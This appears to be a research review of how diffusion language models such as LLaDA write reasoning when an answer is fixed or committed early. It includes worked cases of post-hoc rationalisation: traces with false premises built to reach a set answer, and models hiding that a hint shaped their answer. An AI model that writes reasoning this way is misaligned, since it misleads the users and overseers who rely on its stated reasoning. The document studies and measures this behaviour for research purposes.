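The first problem asks how far Ms. Warren goes if she runs at 6 miles per hour for 20 minutes and then walks at 2 miles per hour for 30 minutes. With the answer left open, LLaDA correctly calculated 2 miles for the run, but then wrote 2 × 1/2 = 2 for the walk and answered 4. With the answer fixed at 3, it wrote 2 × 1/2 = 1 and added 2 + 1 = 3. Every step is now true and leads to the fixed answer, so the trace has fit, support and soundness. LLaDA corrected the multiplication two lines above the answer, where the mistake was, instead of just adjusting the final sum.

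LLaDA tried twice to work out how long Jaime needs to save 135 dollars if she saves 50 dollars a week and spends 46 dollars every second week. In both attempts, it found that she keeps 54 dollars per fortnight. In the first, it subtracted one fortnight's savings from 135 and divided the remaining 81 by 54, but got 3 instead of 1.5 and answered 6 weeks. In the second, with the answer fixed at 5 in advance, it divided 135 by 54 and got 2.5 fortnights. It left out the conversion to 5 weeks, but the trace is otherwise sound.

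In one problem, Thomas is saving for a car that costs 15,000 dollars. He receives 50 dollars a week in the first year, earns 9 dollars an hour for 30 hours a week in the second, and spends 35 dollars a week throughout. His income is 2,600 + 14,040 dollars and he spends 3,640, so he has saved 13,000 and needs 2,000 more. With the answer fixed at 2000, LLaDA incorrectly calculated his second-year earnings as 8,760 and his spending as 8,360. It combined these correctly into savings of 3,000, but then wrote 15000 − 3000 = 2000, when the difference is 12,000.

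A reader who accepts each line of the trace arrives at the fixed answer of 2,000, but the trace is unsound because its last equation is off by 10,000. That equation would be correct with the true savings of 13,000 in place of 3,000. LLaDA may have had the right form for the final step and filled in figures above it that matched a wrong number. The order in which the sampler committed the lines would help settle this, but the printed trace doesn't include it.

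In one word problem, Tommy needs 48 pounds of flour at the lowest cost and can buy 10-pound bags for 10 dollars or 12-pound bags for 13 dollars. Five of the smaller bags cost 50 dollars, and four of the larger ones cost 52. LLaDA's original reasoning covered only the larger bags and gave 52 as the answer. When the answer was fixed at 50, the reasoning compared both sizes and correctly selected the smaller bags. But it calculated 48/10 = 4 bags and a cost of 40 dollars, directly above the fixed answer of 50.

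| Problem and fixed answer | Fit | Support | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jaime, 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the last conversion left out |
| Thomas, 2000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tommy, 50 | In topic and tone | For the choice of bag, not for the number | No |

A sampler that correctly conditions on the answer should rarely produce Tommy's trace, because reasoning that reaches a cost of 40 dollars is seldom followed by an answer of 50. Either LLaDA gives 50 too much probability after such reasoning, or the sampler made an error, perhaps by committing interdependent tokens in the same step.

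The graders' scores cannot show which kind of failure is more common. GPT-4o is instructed to give both the Thomas and Tommy traces a zero, although one reaches the fixed answer through false steps and the other does not lead to that answer. The 43 percent is an estimate of how many traces are sound, and the share that at least support their answer is higher by an unknown amount.

### Scoring a trace by the answer it predicts

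A masked model can help to find the bad traces itself. The experimenter masks the answer again, shows the model some or all of the reasoning, and reads off the probability it gives to the correct answer. For a question $c$, the visible part of the reasoning $r$ and correct answer tokens $a_j^*$, Horvitz and colleagues define the score

$$\phi(r\mid c,a^*)=\sum_{j}\log p_\theta(a_j=a_j^*\mid c,r).$$

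For a complete trace and a one-token answer, this is the logarithm of the second factor in Bayes' rule, the probability of the fixed span given the surrounding text. For longer answers it is an approximation, because it adds up the tokens' log-probabilities as if the tokens were independent.

To grade the 1,419 posterior traces, they revealed each one from left to right and averaged the score over all steps. This average separated the traces that GPT-4o accepted from those it rejected with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.74. This means that a random accepted trace has a higher score than a random rejected one 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is good enough to remove many bad traces from a large collection, but too weak to confirm that any single trace is good.

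The score measures how well a trace supports the answer more directly than whether its reasoning is sound. It should fall once Tommy's trace reaches 40 dollars. The error in Thomas's trace is harder to detect, because "= 2000" at the end makes the answer 2000 very likely, whether or not the subtraction is right. Averaging the score over the earlier steps may help, but when little of the trace is visible, the score mostly reflects how easily the model can guess the answer from the question. Easy questions probably also get better traces, so part of the 0.74 may come from differences in problem difficulty.

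The same score works on reasoning that the model writes without a fixed answer. LLaDA wrote solutions to the GSM8K test problems from left to right, and Horvitz and colleagues measured how well the score of a half-finished solution predicted whether the final answer would be right. At intermediate steps, it predicted this better than the process reward model did. The comparison somewhat favors the score, because it uses the correct answer and a process reward model ordinarily works without it.

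Two autoregressive models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did much worse with an equivalent score for most of the generation. This comparison is also imperfect, because each model scored its own solutions and the analysis kept only those that finished within 128 tokens (703 of 1,319 for Llama and 578 for Qwen). Still, the result suggests that LLaDA connects an answer to partly written reasoning, and a fixed answer can influence the reasoning only if the model has learned that connection.

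### Fixing pieces of the reasoning instead

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models*, fixing parts of a correct solution and leaving the answer open. They wanted to repair a weakness in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses to each problem and learns from those that earn a reward.

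In the method they started from, the model writes eight responses to a problem, and each correct final answer earns a reward of 1. The training signal for response $i$ is its reward minus the group average,

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j.$$

If all eight responses are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from exactly the problems it most needs to practise. Zhao and colleagues intervene only in this case:

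1. Cut a known correct solution into pieces of 5 to 10 tokens, leaving out the final answer.
2. For each of eight new responses, choose between 20 and 60 percent of the pieces at random and fix them at their original positions.
3. Let the model fill in everything else, including the answer.
4. Replace up to half of the original group with new responses whose answers are correct, and train on the mixed group.

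The answer was left out to prevent reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward while neglecting the reasoning. Leaving it out also makes final-answer accuracy informative again.

One example asks for the area of the largest triangle inscribed in a circle of radius 6 with a diameter as one side. The fixed pieces included the length of the base, part of a sentence about the height, and the fragment "12 ×" near the end. LLaDA filled in the height as 6 and wrote the triangle area formula so that "12 ×" became part of 1/2 × 12 × 6 = 36. The text before the fragment sets up this product, so the model did more than join the pieces grammatically.

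The method reduced the share of groups with no correct response by about 60 percent, though eight further attempts would have produced some of this reduction even without hints. Training LLaDA-8B-Instruct this way raised accuracy from 81.5 to 83.6 percent on GSM8K, from 39.0 to 42.8 percent on MATH500, a harder set of problems, and from 14.5 to 18.1 percent on AMC competition problems. It had a consistent but small advantage over two competing methods trained from the same starting point. UniGRPO reached 82.2, 39.2 and 15.0 percent on the three tests, and DiffuGRPO reached 81.9, 40.2 and 17.5 percent.

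Training with the whole solution fixed and only the answer left to generate also beat training without hints. But fixing only pieces of the solution did better on all three benchmarks, averaged over three runs. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the text the model writes between the pieces. That text is close to what the model would write at test time, and only versions that lead to a correct answer enter the training group. A complete solution by another author may contain steps and phrasing to which the model assigns low probability, and learning from those shifts the model away from how it normally reasons.

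Their results from training on the fixed tokens themselves are consistent with this explanation. Training was most stable when the model learned only from the 20 percent of hint positions where it was least certain of the next word. Learning from all of them made accuracy fluctuate, presumably because some hints contradicted the model's confident predictions.

None of this shows that the connecting text is sound. The reward depends on the final answer, so a response with a false step between two correct pieces can still enter the training group.

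### Rationalising a visible answer

A model that is given the answer may write steps that appear to lead to it instead of solving the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of unfaithful reasoning, describes a model that was given the hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. In related tests, models usually adopted an answer from the prompt and justified it, and almost never mentioned that the hint had influenced them.

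Justifying even a correct answer produces measurably different reasoning from solving the problem. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) had seven open autoregressive models either solve mathematics problems or justify correct answers they were given. It kept only correct solutions, so both kinds of reasoning ended in the same answers, and it excluded the instruction to justify from the comparison. The two kinds still differed by more than chance in all seven models. The difference was strongest in ordinary instruction-tuned models and weakest in those trained on the output of a reasoning model. This difference doesn't imply that the justifications contain more errors.

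Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly reasoning depends on an answer in the prompt. Their first measure, lexical anchoring, is the share of the answer's distinctive words that reappear in the reasoning. The second, trajectory anchoring, is the average drop in the model's uncertainty about each next token when the answer becomes visible:

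$$A_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid c,r_{<t})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid c,a,r_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

$H$ is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), $T$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and $r_{<t}$ is the reasoning before token $t$. The third measure, probabilistic anchoring, is the fraction by which the answer's surprisal under the model falls when the model is given the reasoning.

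Peng and colleagues scaled the second and third measures from reasoning written without the answer to the answer itself presented as reasoning. Of the traces that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, wrote with the answer visible, only 38.0 percent fell into the lower half on both measures, which they call the "Reason" zone. Telling the model to hide the answer until the end made the results slightly worse. Lexical anchoring fell from 41.9 to 40.2 on their scale, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Having the model first write a skeleton of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", put 54.8 percent of the traces in the "Reason" zone.

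They then trained other models on reasoning of this kind. Qwen3-8B fell from 70.0 to 33.3 percent on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, after training on ordinary answer-visible traces. The visible answer cannot explain all of this drop. Peng and colleagues note that the training questions, which came from a public chatbot comparison site, contained little mathematics at that level. Even their best method, which greatly reduced anchoring, left the model at 44.2 percent.

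A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect. It compared answer-visible traces on 16,000 questions with reasoning that a strong model had produced in the usual direction. Models trained on the answer-visible traces scored 44.0 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, while those trained on the usual reasoning scored 45.2. With a different model producing and judging the data, the scores were 35.4 and 37.8. Making the answer visible thus appears to lower the score by 1.2 to 2.4 points in this setting.

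These experiments also give the model a different kind of answer than clamping does. Peng and colleagues use complete replies to open-ended questions, which contain plenty of material to copy, while a GSM8K answer is usually a single number. Some trajectory anchoring is the goal when someone wants a text to prepare for its ending, because an ending that never changed the model's predictions would have no influence on the text. This dependence becomes a problem when another model has to learn from the text and then reason without the answer.

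Trajectory anchoring would be easy to measure in LLaDA. One could run the model twice on the same partly finished trace, once with the answer block filled in and once with it masked, and compare the model's uncertainty at each position in the trace that is still masked. This would also show how far back into the trace the answer's influence extends.

### What the fine-tuning gains can answer

There is a theoretical reply to the charge of rationalisation. A prompt that asks a model to justify an answer may elicit a kind of text that the model would never write while solving a problem. Exact posterior sampling cannot do this, because a trace with no chance of appearing when the answer is open has none when it is fixed. It selects from the model's ordinary reasoning. A standard identity describes the effect of training on such samples:

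$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a\mid c)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p_\theta(r\mid c,a)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a,r\mid c)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the change to the model's parameters that most increases the probability of the correct answer, counting every way the model could reach it. The right-hand side is the average change from training on posterior traces together with their answers. The two are equal, so training on these traces makes the model more likely to solve the problem without seeing the answer. The identity does not establish whether the steps are true, and it assumes exact posterior samples, which real traces like Tommy's are not.

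To test the practical effect, Horvitz and colleagues had LLaDA-8B-Base write posterior traces for all 7,473 training problems, then trained the same model on them. At test time, the model had to produce both the reasoning and the answer.

| Training data for LLaDA-8B-Base | GSM8K test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (with the answer template) | 51.2% |
| Human-written reasoning | 64.6% |
| Posterior traces | 66.1% |

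The gain over the untrained model is far too large to be noise. The lead over human reasoning is about 20 of the 1,319 test problems, which is too few to rank the two. The human data was also at a disadvantage, because Horvitz and colleagues kept only the last 144 tokens of the reasoning, so about 12 percent of the examples lost their beginnings.

This is good evidence against the strong version of the objection, that answer-conditioned reasoning teaches a model habits that fail when the answer isn't provided. But the test problems resemble the training problems, and Peng and colleagues found the worst damage on unfamiliar tasks. It is also unclear how much the fixed answers contributed to the gain. The base model could already solve about half of such problems, and training it on its own correct solutions, sampled without the answer, might have produced a similar gain.

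Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the training traces were sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial grade-school problems whose reasoning a program could check. When the training data paired each problem with reasoning from an unrelated one, the models still answered 82 percent of familiar problems correctly but never produced a valid trace. Even after training only on valid reasoning, 31.6 percent of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid steps. These are small, controlled settings, but they show that we can't infer the quality of LLaDA's posterior traces from the 66.1 percent.

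More recent methods avoid training on text written with the answer in view. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), an autoregressive model writes a solution from the question alone. A second copy of the model, the teacher, also sees the reference solution, and the first copy learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. *Learning from the Self-future* (2026) adapts this to diffusion models by taking an answer that the model itself generated and fixing it at the end of the teacher's canvas. It reports better accuracy than both reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning on four reasoning tasks.

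The benefit may be limited when the extra information is specific to one problem. According to an analysis cited in *dOPSD* (2026), a student without that information can learn only a weak average of what teachers with different information would do. In the paper's method for diffusion models, the teacher is therefore given a later stage of the student's own denoising run, with more of the canvas filled in, instead of a reference solution.

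## If a wrong answer is fixed first, does the reasoning defend it, contradict it or ignore it?

A diffusion model that commits to a wrong answer early can then write false premises that lead to it. Horvitz and colleagues show one such case in LLaDA, step by step. It is less clear how often this happens, or whether the model would do the same for a wrong answer that a user had fixed in place.

The direct experiment would be to write a wrong answer into the answer block, let the model fill in the reasoning, and check which answer the reasoning leads to. Such experiments seem to be rare, and most published figures are for wrong answers that the model itself committed to. The two cases are similar in one respect, because the network's input doesn't show whether the model or a user placed a token. But the model's own wrong answer is one it was likely to give, whereas a user can insert one that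 it would almost never give.

### Which wrong answers should the reasoning support?

Even a perfect sampler would respond differently to different wrong answers. In the example of the baker who fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9, the user might fix the answer at 24, the number of rolls before the sale. Suppose, with invented figures, that when the answer isn't fixed, the model reasons correctly in 90 percent of runs and leaves out the sale in 5 percent. It answers 24 in 90 percent of the runs that leave out the sale and, by a slip, in 0.1 percent of the runs with correct reasoning.

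By Bayes' rule, the faulty reasoning has weight 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and the correct reasoning has weight 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. Faulty reasoning that leads to 24 is therefore fifty times as likely as correct reasoning followed by an answer it contradicts.

Now suppose the user fixes the answer at 98, which is more rolls than the baker made. The model might produce reasoning that arrives at 98 once in 100,000 runs, and might slip from correct reasoning to 98 once in 10,000. The weights are then about 0.000009 for the reasoning that arrives at 98 and 0.00009 for the correct reasoning. The correct reasoning is ten times as likely, so most samples contradict the fixed answer.

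When the fixed wrong answer is plausible, correct conditioning produces reasoning that leads to it, so such reasoning doesn't show that the sampler has failed. For an absurd answer, the outcome depends on the relative probability of two very rare events, and a trained network has seen few examples of either.

### The Kylar example

Horvitz and colleagues print a problem in which Kylar buys 16 glasses. One glass costs 5 dollars, but every second glass costs 60 percent of that. Eight glasses at 5 dollars cost 40 dollars, eight at 3 dollars cost 24, and the total is 64. LLaDA answered 48 under any-order decoding. The table shows LLaDA's text in reading order and, for each result, the first printed snapshot of the canvas that contains it.

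| Line | LLaDA's text | Correct | Result visible by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses at full price | 16/2 = 8 | 8 | Step 127 |
| Cost of these 8 glasses | 6 × 5 = 30 | 8 × 5 = 40 | Step 127 |
| Discounted price | 5 × 60% = 3.60 | 3 | Step 127 |
| Cost of the other 8 glasses | 5 × 3.60 = 18 | 8 × 3 = 24 | Step 40 |
| Total | 30 + 18 = 48 | 64 | Step 20 |
| Solution | 48 | 64 | Step 10 |

LLaDA filled in the text backwards from the answer. By step 10, the canvas held the solution and the last digit of the line above it. LLaDA then wrote a sum equal to 48, which required one purchase of 30 dollars and another of 18. To get 30, it multiplied the 5-dollar price by 6, in a sentence that still refers to "these 8 glasses". It got 18 by multiplying 5 by 3.60, although 60 percent of 5 is 3 and there were again eight glasses.

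Both of these multiplications and the final addition are correct. The reasoning supports 48, but it is unsound because the discounted price and the numbers of glasses are wrong. A reader who checks only the arithmetic would catch the wrong price, because LLaDA writes out 5 × 60% = 3.60, but would miss the wrong numbers of glasses.

The number 48 was probably not arbitrary. Sixteen glasses at the discounted price of 3 dollars cost 48 dollars, so LLaDA may have applied the discount to every glass in its first few steps. If so, the written reasoning doesn't show the actual mistake, because it has some of the glasses at full price and gets the discounted price wrong.

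This is a single example, which Horvitz and colleagues chose to illustrate the behaviour. The 48 was fixed before the false premises, but that doesn't prove it caused them. Still, nothing in the problem suggests the amounts 30 and 18, and they are hard to explain except as numbers chosen to add up to 48.

### Filling order and accuracy on GSM8K

To see how common early answers are, Horvitz and colleagues recorded the filling order on 500 GSM8K problems, with a canvas of 128 positions.

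| Model and decoding | Accuracy | Average step at which the answer appears | Tokens written, without end-of-text markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, any-order | 53.4% | 16.9 | 75.0 |
| LLaDA, blocks of 32 | 76.8% | 82.8 | 112.3 |
| LLaDA, left to right | 79.0% | 84.3 | 115.3 |
| Dream, any-order | 34.2% | 18.7 | 24.3 |
| Dream, blocks of 32 | 77.6% | 76.3 | 103.1 |
| Dream, left to right | 76.4% | 78.1 | 105.1 |

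In LLaDA, any-order decoding makes the answer appear about 66 steps earlier and lowers accuracy by 23 points. We can't attribute the whole drop to the early answer, because the responses are also much shorter. End-of-text markers are easy to predict, so the sampler tends to commit them first, which leaves less room for reasoning. Dream's responses average only 24 tokens, enough for an answer and perhaps a line of working. Its low score probably reflects missing reasoning more than reasoning that defends a wrong answer.

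### How often does the answer come first?

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, kept the responses long by preventing the sampler from committing end-of-text markers early. They call a response answer-first if the sampler commits the answer before the median token of the reasoning printed above it. If $t^*$ is the median commitment time of the answer's tokens and $\tau$ that of the reasoning, the response is answer-first when

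$$g=t^*-\tau<0.$$

By this definition, the sampler may still commit nearly half the reasoning before the answer. Yeom and colleagues therefore also measure backfill, the share of reasoning tokens committed after the answer.

They compare three policies for choosing the next position:

- Unrestricted decoding is ordinary any-order decoding.
- Frontier gating can commit only the first remaining mask and the 15 positions after it.
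- Semi-autoregressive decoding is block decoding with blocks of 32 positions.

The policies differ only in where the sampler may write. The standard setup has 512 positions and 512 steps, and the sampler always takes the most probable token.

On 1,069 GSM8K problems, LLaDA-8B scored 76.9 percent with unrestricted decoding and 82.5 percent with frontier gating. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered the first score to 74.3 percent and raised the second to 83.2 percent. Under unrestricted decoding, it also raised the share of answer-first responses, in which the model settles the answer before most of the reasoning, from 15.9 to 24.5 percent. On a set of 247 problems, semi-autoregressive decoding did about as well as gating with the plain prompt (84.2 against 84.6 percent) and slightly worse with the longer one (85.4 against 87.4 percent).

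Yeom and colleagues then looked at the problems LLaDA got wrong with unrestricted decoding. With the plain prompt, gating corrected 59.5 percent of the answer-first errors but only 16.4 percent of the others. The model could evidently solve many of these problems when it had to write the reasoning first. But the split between the two groups was not random, so the answer-first errors may have been easier to correct for some other reason.

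The results on MATH-500 depend on canvas length. The table shows the backfill under unrestricted decoding, followed by the accuracy gain from gating, in percentage points. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA trained further on preferences between responses.

| Canvas length | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80%, +9.3 | 84%, +13.0 | 2%, +3.2 |
| 512 | 77%, +8.1 | 80%, +6.9 | 2%, +2.4 |
| 768 | 46%, +1.2 | Not run | Not run |
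| 1,024 | 2%, +0.4 | 6%, +4.9 | 1%, +5.3 |

On the shorter canvases, the two LLaDA models typically fix an answer early and then fill the remaining space around it (backfill). At 512 positions, gating raised accuracy from 27.5 to 35.6 percent for LLaDA-8B, from 26.7 to 33.6 for LLaDA-1.5 and from 40.5 to 42.9 for Dream. LLaDA's gain shrinks as backfill disappears. Dream has almost no backfill at any length, so backfill can't explain its gains. At 1,024 positions, 54 of Dream's responses without gating filled the canvas, and all 54 were wrong. Excluding them reduces its gain to 1.0 point.

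Gating made no measurable difference on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. A function has no short conclusion that the model could commit separately from the working, so an early commitment has less to distort.

These measurements count tokens by when they appear and don't show whether the backfilled reasoning leads to the answer. A response with 80 percent backfill could look like the Kylar text or contain correct reasoning above a wrong number.

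### Delaying the answer

Yeom and colleagues also tested directly whether an early answer does harm. They turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions, using answers of similar size from other problems as the three wrong options. The canvas contained a fixed heading for the reasoning, 280 masks, a fixed heading for the final answer, and one mask for the chosen option's letter.

In one condition, the sampler could not fill the answer position until step 140, about halfway through. In the control condition, it could not fill a particular reasoning position until that same step. It would otherwise have filled that position at about the same time as the answer.

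| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying a reasoning token, so early answers cause some errors. In LLaDA-8B, the delay corrected 4.5 percent of answers and made 1.2 percent wrong. In Dream, it corrected 18.0 percent and made 3.6 percent wrong.

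The delay left LLaDA-8B's choice unchanged in about 93 percent of cases, so most of its early answers are the ones it would have given anyway, and many are correct. This limits how far we can generalise from the Kylar example, because the model can usually write reasoning that agrees with an early answer without inventing anything.

With a fixed answer heading, LLaDA-8B committed to its answer 2 percent of the way through the run, compared with 23 percent in its free-form MATH responses. Dream committed at 0.7 percent, compared with 42 percent. The tasks also differ, but the contrast suggests that reserving a slot for the answer encourages early commitment, even in a model that otherwise answers late.

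### Answers that settle before the sampler commits them

A masked position has a most probable token at every step, even before the sampler commits one. In *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, Kim and Choi (2026) compare the step at which the answer position settles on its final token with the step at which the sampler commits that token. They count the answer as settled from the first recorded step after which its most probable token never changes.

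Their main model, LaViDa, is a diffusion model that answers questions about images. It had 64 steps to fill 128 positions in a single block, again without early end-of-text markers.

| Benchmark | Answer settles | Answer committed | Rationale positions unwritten when the answer settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| V*Bench (finding small details) | Step 6.4 | Step 23.7 | 89.4% |
| M³CoT (multi-step questions) | Step 0.9 | Step 7.6 | 98.1% |
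| ScienceQA (science questions) | Step 1.9 | Step 12.1 | 96.2% |

Wrong answers settled about as early as correct ones. On M³CoT, 97.1 percent of the rationale was still unwritten when a wrong answer settled, and 98.5 percent when a correct one did. An early answer therefore doesn't show whether the model has good reason to be confident or is guessing. These questions are multiple-choice, so each answer is a single letter. A number from a long calculation may take longer to settle.

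Until the sampler commits the answer, its position holds a mask, and the network doesn't receive the candidate from the previous step. Reasoning written between steps 6 and 23 on V*Bench therefore can't be a response to a visible answer. If it agrees with the answer, both probably come from the same reading of the question. The committed token may then influence the reasoning less than the order of commitment suggests, because the model was already likely to give that answer. Planting an answer the model was unlikely to give would show whether the agreement comes from the token or from the reading of the question.

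Kim and Choi also reduced the block length from 128 to 8 on V*Bench. The answer then settled at step 53.8, with only 1.7 percent of the rationale unwritten. Much of this change is automatic, because the answer position can't be observed until the sampler reaches its block. Accuracy fell slightly, from 41.9 to 39.8 percent, and the fall came from responses with no recognisable answer.

Horvitz and colleagues exploit early settling to save computation. Their sampler adds up the model's uncertainty over the answer tokens and, when the total falls below a threshold, stops writing the reasoning and fills in the answer. On GSM8K, with blocks of 32, this made LLaDA 1.3 times faster and lowered accuracy only from 79.4 to 78.6 percent. By that point, further reasoning rarely changes the answer. Dream gained less speed (1.1 times) and lost more accuracy, from 79.8 to 76.7 percent. (Whether an early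 answer amounts to a plan is a separate question.)

### Does LLaDA wait when the answer is hard?

Experiments by Yu and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. LLaDA fixed its answers to hard questions much later than its answers to easy ones, and its GSM8K score fell only slightly when it was asked to answer first. They conclude that the delay gives the model time to work out the reasoning, wherever the answer appears in the text.

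The best evidence for this is their own arithmetic test, in which the model has to find three or four numbers in a long passage of irrelevant sentences before it can calculate.

| Model and decoding | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, most confident token first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, strictly left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | 91.8% | 29.4% |

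When the prompt required the answer first, LLaDA scored ten points higher if it could choose its own filling order than if it had to fill from left to right. On problems of the form $(X+Y)\times Z$, its provisional answers improved from about 25 percent correct at step 20 to about 35 percent at the end, so delaying the answer helped.

The delay has limits, however. For $X+Y-Z$, the answer is about as easy to predict as the numbers needed to calculate it. LLaDA committed the answer at step 13 on average, and its accuracy stayed near 55 percent from step 20 on. The long delay on the hardest problems didn't help either. LLaDA got one of 109 right, and it committed that answer earlier than most of the wrong ones.

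Answering first hurt Dream far more than LLaDA on GSM8K, but on the arithmetic test their relative losses were about equal, at 16 percent for Dream and 17 percent for LLaDA. Dream's autoregressive origin therefore doesn't make it more sensitive to order than LLaDA on every task.

#### Comparing the GSM8K scores

LLaDA's small drop in accuracy on GSM8K is less impressive given its scores in other experiments. Yu and colleagues report about 55 percent in both orders, well below what the same model achieves with block decoding.

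| LLaDA on GSM8K | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, reasoning first or answer first | About 55% |
| Horvitz and colleagues, any-order | 53.4% |
| Yeom and colleagues, unrestricted, early end-of-text markers allowed | 52.8% |
| Yeom and colleagues, unrestricted, early end-of-text markers suppressed | 75.6% |
| Yeom and colleagues, prompt asks for the answer only | 45.7% |
| Horvitz and colleagues, blocks of 32 | 76.8% |

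In the run that scored 52.8 percent, essentially no text came before the answer in 90.8 percent of the responses. Suppressing the end-of-text markers reduced this share to 3.2 percent and raised accuracy by 23 points. Yu and colleagues also let LLaDA fill the whole canvas as a single block, and their list of settings doesn't mention suppressing these markers.

If many of their GSM8K responses were also little more than bare answers, the requested order could hardly have affected accuracy, because there was little reasoning to put before or after the answer. This is an inference from similar scores, and their prompts required separate headings for the answer and the reasoning, which may have prevented some of the collapse. The arithmetic test, where LLaDA's loss was 17 percent, is still better evidence that the model can usefully delay an answer.

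The two groups also seem to disagree about how difficulty affects when the answer appears. Yeom and colleagues found that answer-first responses became more common on harder problems, rising from 36.4 percent at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 92.2 percent at the hardest. On GSM8K, they rose from 4.5 to 41.1 percent as the reference solutions took more steps. But Yu and colleagues found that harder answers came later.

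Both results can be true, since one concerns the step at which the answer appears and the other its position relative to the reasoning. Hard problems need longer reasoning, and the sampler may commit a hard answer later than an easy one but still before most of that reasoning. In Yu and colleagues' own figures for MATH-500, the answer is complete by step 49 of 256 at the easiest level and step 72 at the hardest. Both steps fall within the first third of the run, as in the unrestricted runs by Yeom and colleagues. LLaDA does commit hard answers later, but on competition mathematics it still commits them too early.

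### Steering autoregressive models to wrong answers

Researchers can push an autoregressive model towards a wrong answer before it reasons, although they can't place the answer on a canvas. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five small Gemma and Qwen models, using yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, social behaviour and sport.

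They recorded each model's internal state just before the reasoning began and averaged these states separately for runs that ended in yes and runs that ended in no. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. Adding a multiple of it to the internal state at every later token pushes the model towards one of the answers. In most cases, the direction also predicted the final answer before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9. It worked less well on the logic questions, where the models depend more on their written steps.

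When steering produced a wrong answer, a second language model sorted the reasoning into four categories, based on whether all the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

Sound reasoning should not lead to a wrong answer, and the models' reasoning failed through confabulation, non-entailment and hallucination. In one confabulation, a model steered towards yes claimed that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and then accepted an implausible sentence about him. In cases of non-entailment, the model stated true facts but drew the wrong conclusion. Hallucination became more common as the steering grew stronger, which suggests that some of the wrong answers came from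 general damage to the model. Steering just as strongly in random directions also changed many answers, up to about half, which is the rate expected from guessing.

In these terms, the Kylar text is a confabulation, because its false premises lead to the answer. In the flour problem, LLaDA calculated a cost of 40 dollars directly above a fixed answer of 50. That text is a hallucination, because it contains a false step and its conclusion doesn't follow. Diffusion models produce at least two of the three failures, though nobody knows in what proportions.

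Cox and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. They steered the model at every token, including the answer, so non-entailment may mean only that steering changed the answer after the reasoning had ended normally. Clamping avoids this ambiguity because the wrong answer is ordinary text and can affect the reasoning only through the network's predictions.

They also intervened on the reasoning instead of the answer. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers to the anachronism questions in every model. A model that can answer without its reasoning may therefore still follow bad reasoning. On a diffusion canvas, a committed answer can't change in this way, so the experimenter has to mask it again to find out whether the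 reasoning would have overturned it.

### A test with planted answers

*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) uses this kind of masking in a closely related design. It gives a diffusion model correct evidence, corrupted evidence or none early in a run, and saves the unfinished reasoning at a chosen step. It then places that reasoning in another run on the same problem, masks the decision, and lets the model decide again. The prompt, the evidence and the later decoding stay the same, so any change in the decision must come from the transplanted reasoning. The controls include a shuffled version of the reasoning and a fully masked one. The design would work equally well with planted answers instead of evidence.

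A test for planted answers could run as follows.

1. Choose problems that the model usually solves with the answer open. For each one, prepare the right answer, a plausible wrong one and an absurd one, all with the same number of tokens. For the baker these could be 15, 24 and 98. The plausible one should come from the model's own mistakes.
2. Fix each answer in turn and let the model write the reasoning many times. Draw tokens at random, one per step, and suppress early end-of-text markers. As a control, write the reasoning with the answer masked until the end.
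3. Mask the answer again, along with any copy of it in the reasoning. Without the second precaution, a last line such as "= 24" would give the answer away.
4. Measure how probable the planted answer is, given only the question and the remaining reasoning.

For a question $c$, reasoning $r$ and planted answer $a$, the effect of planting is

$$S(a)=\mathbb{E}_{r\,\mid\,a\text{ fixed}}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid c,r)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{r\,\mid\,a\text{ open}}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid c,r)\big].$$

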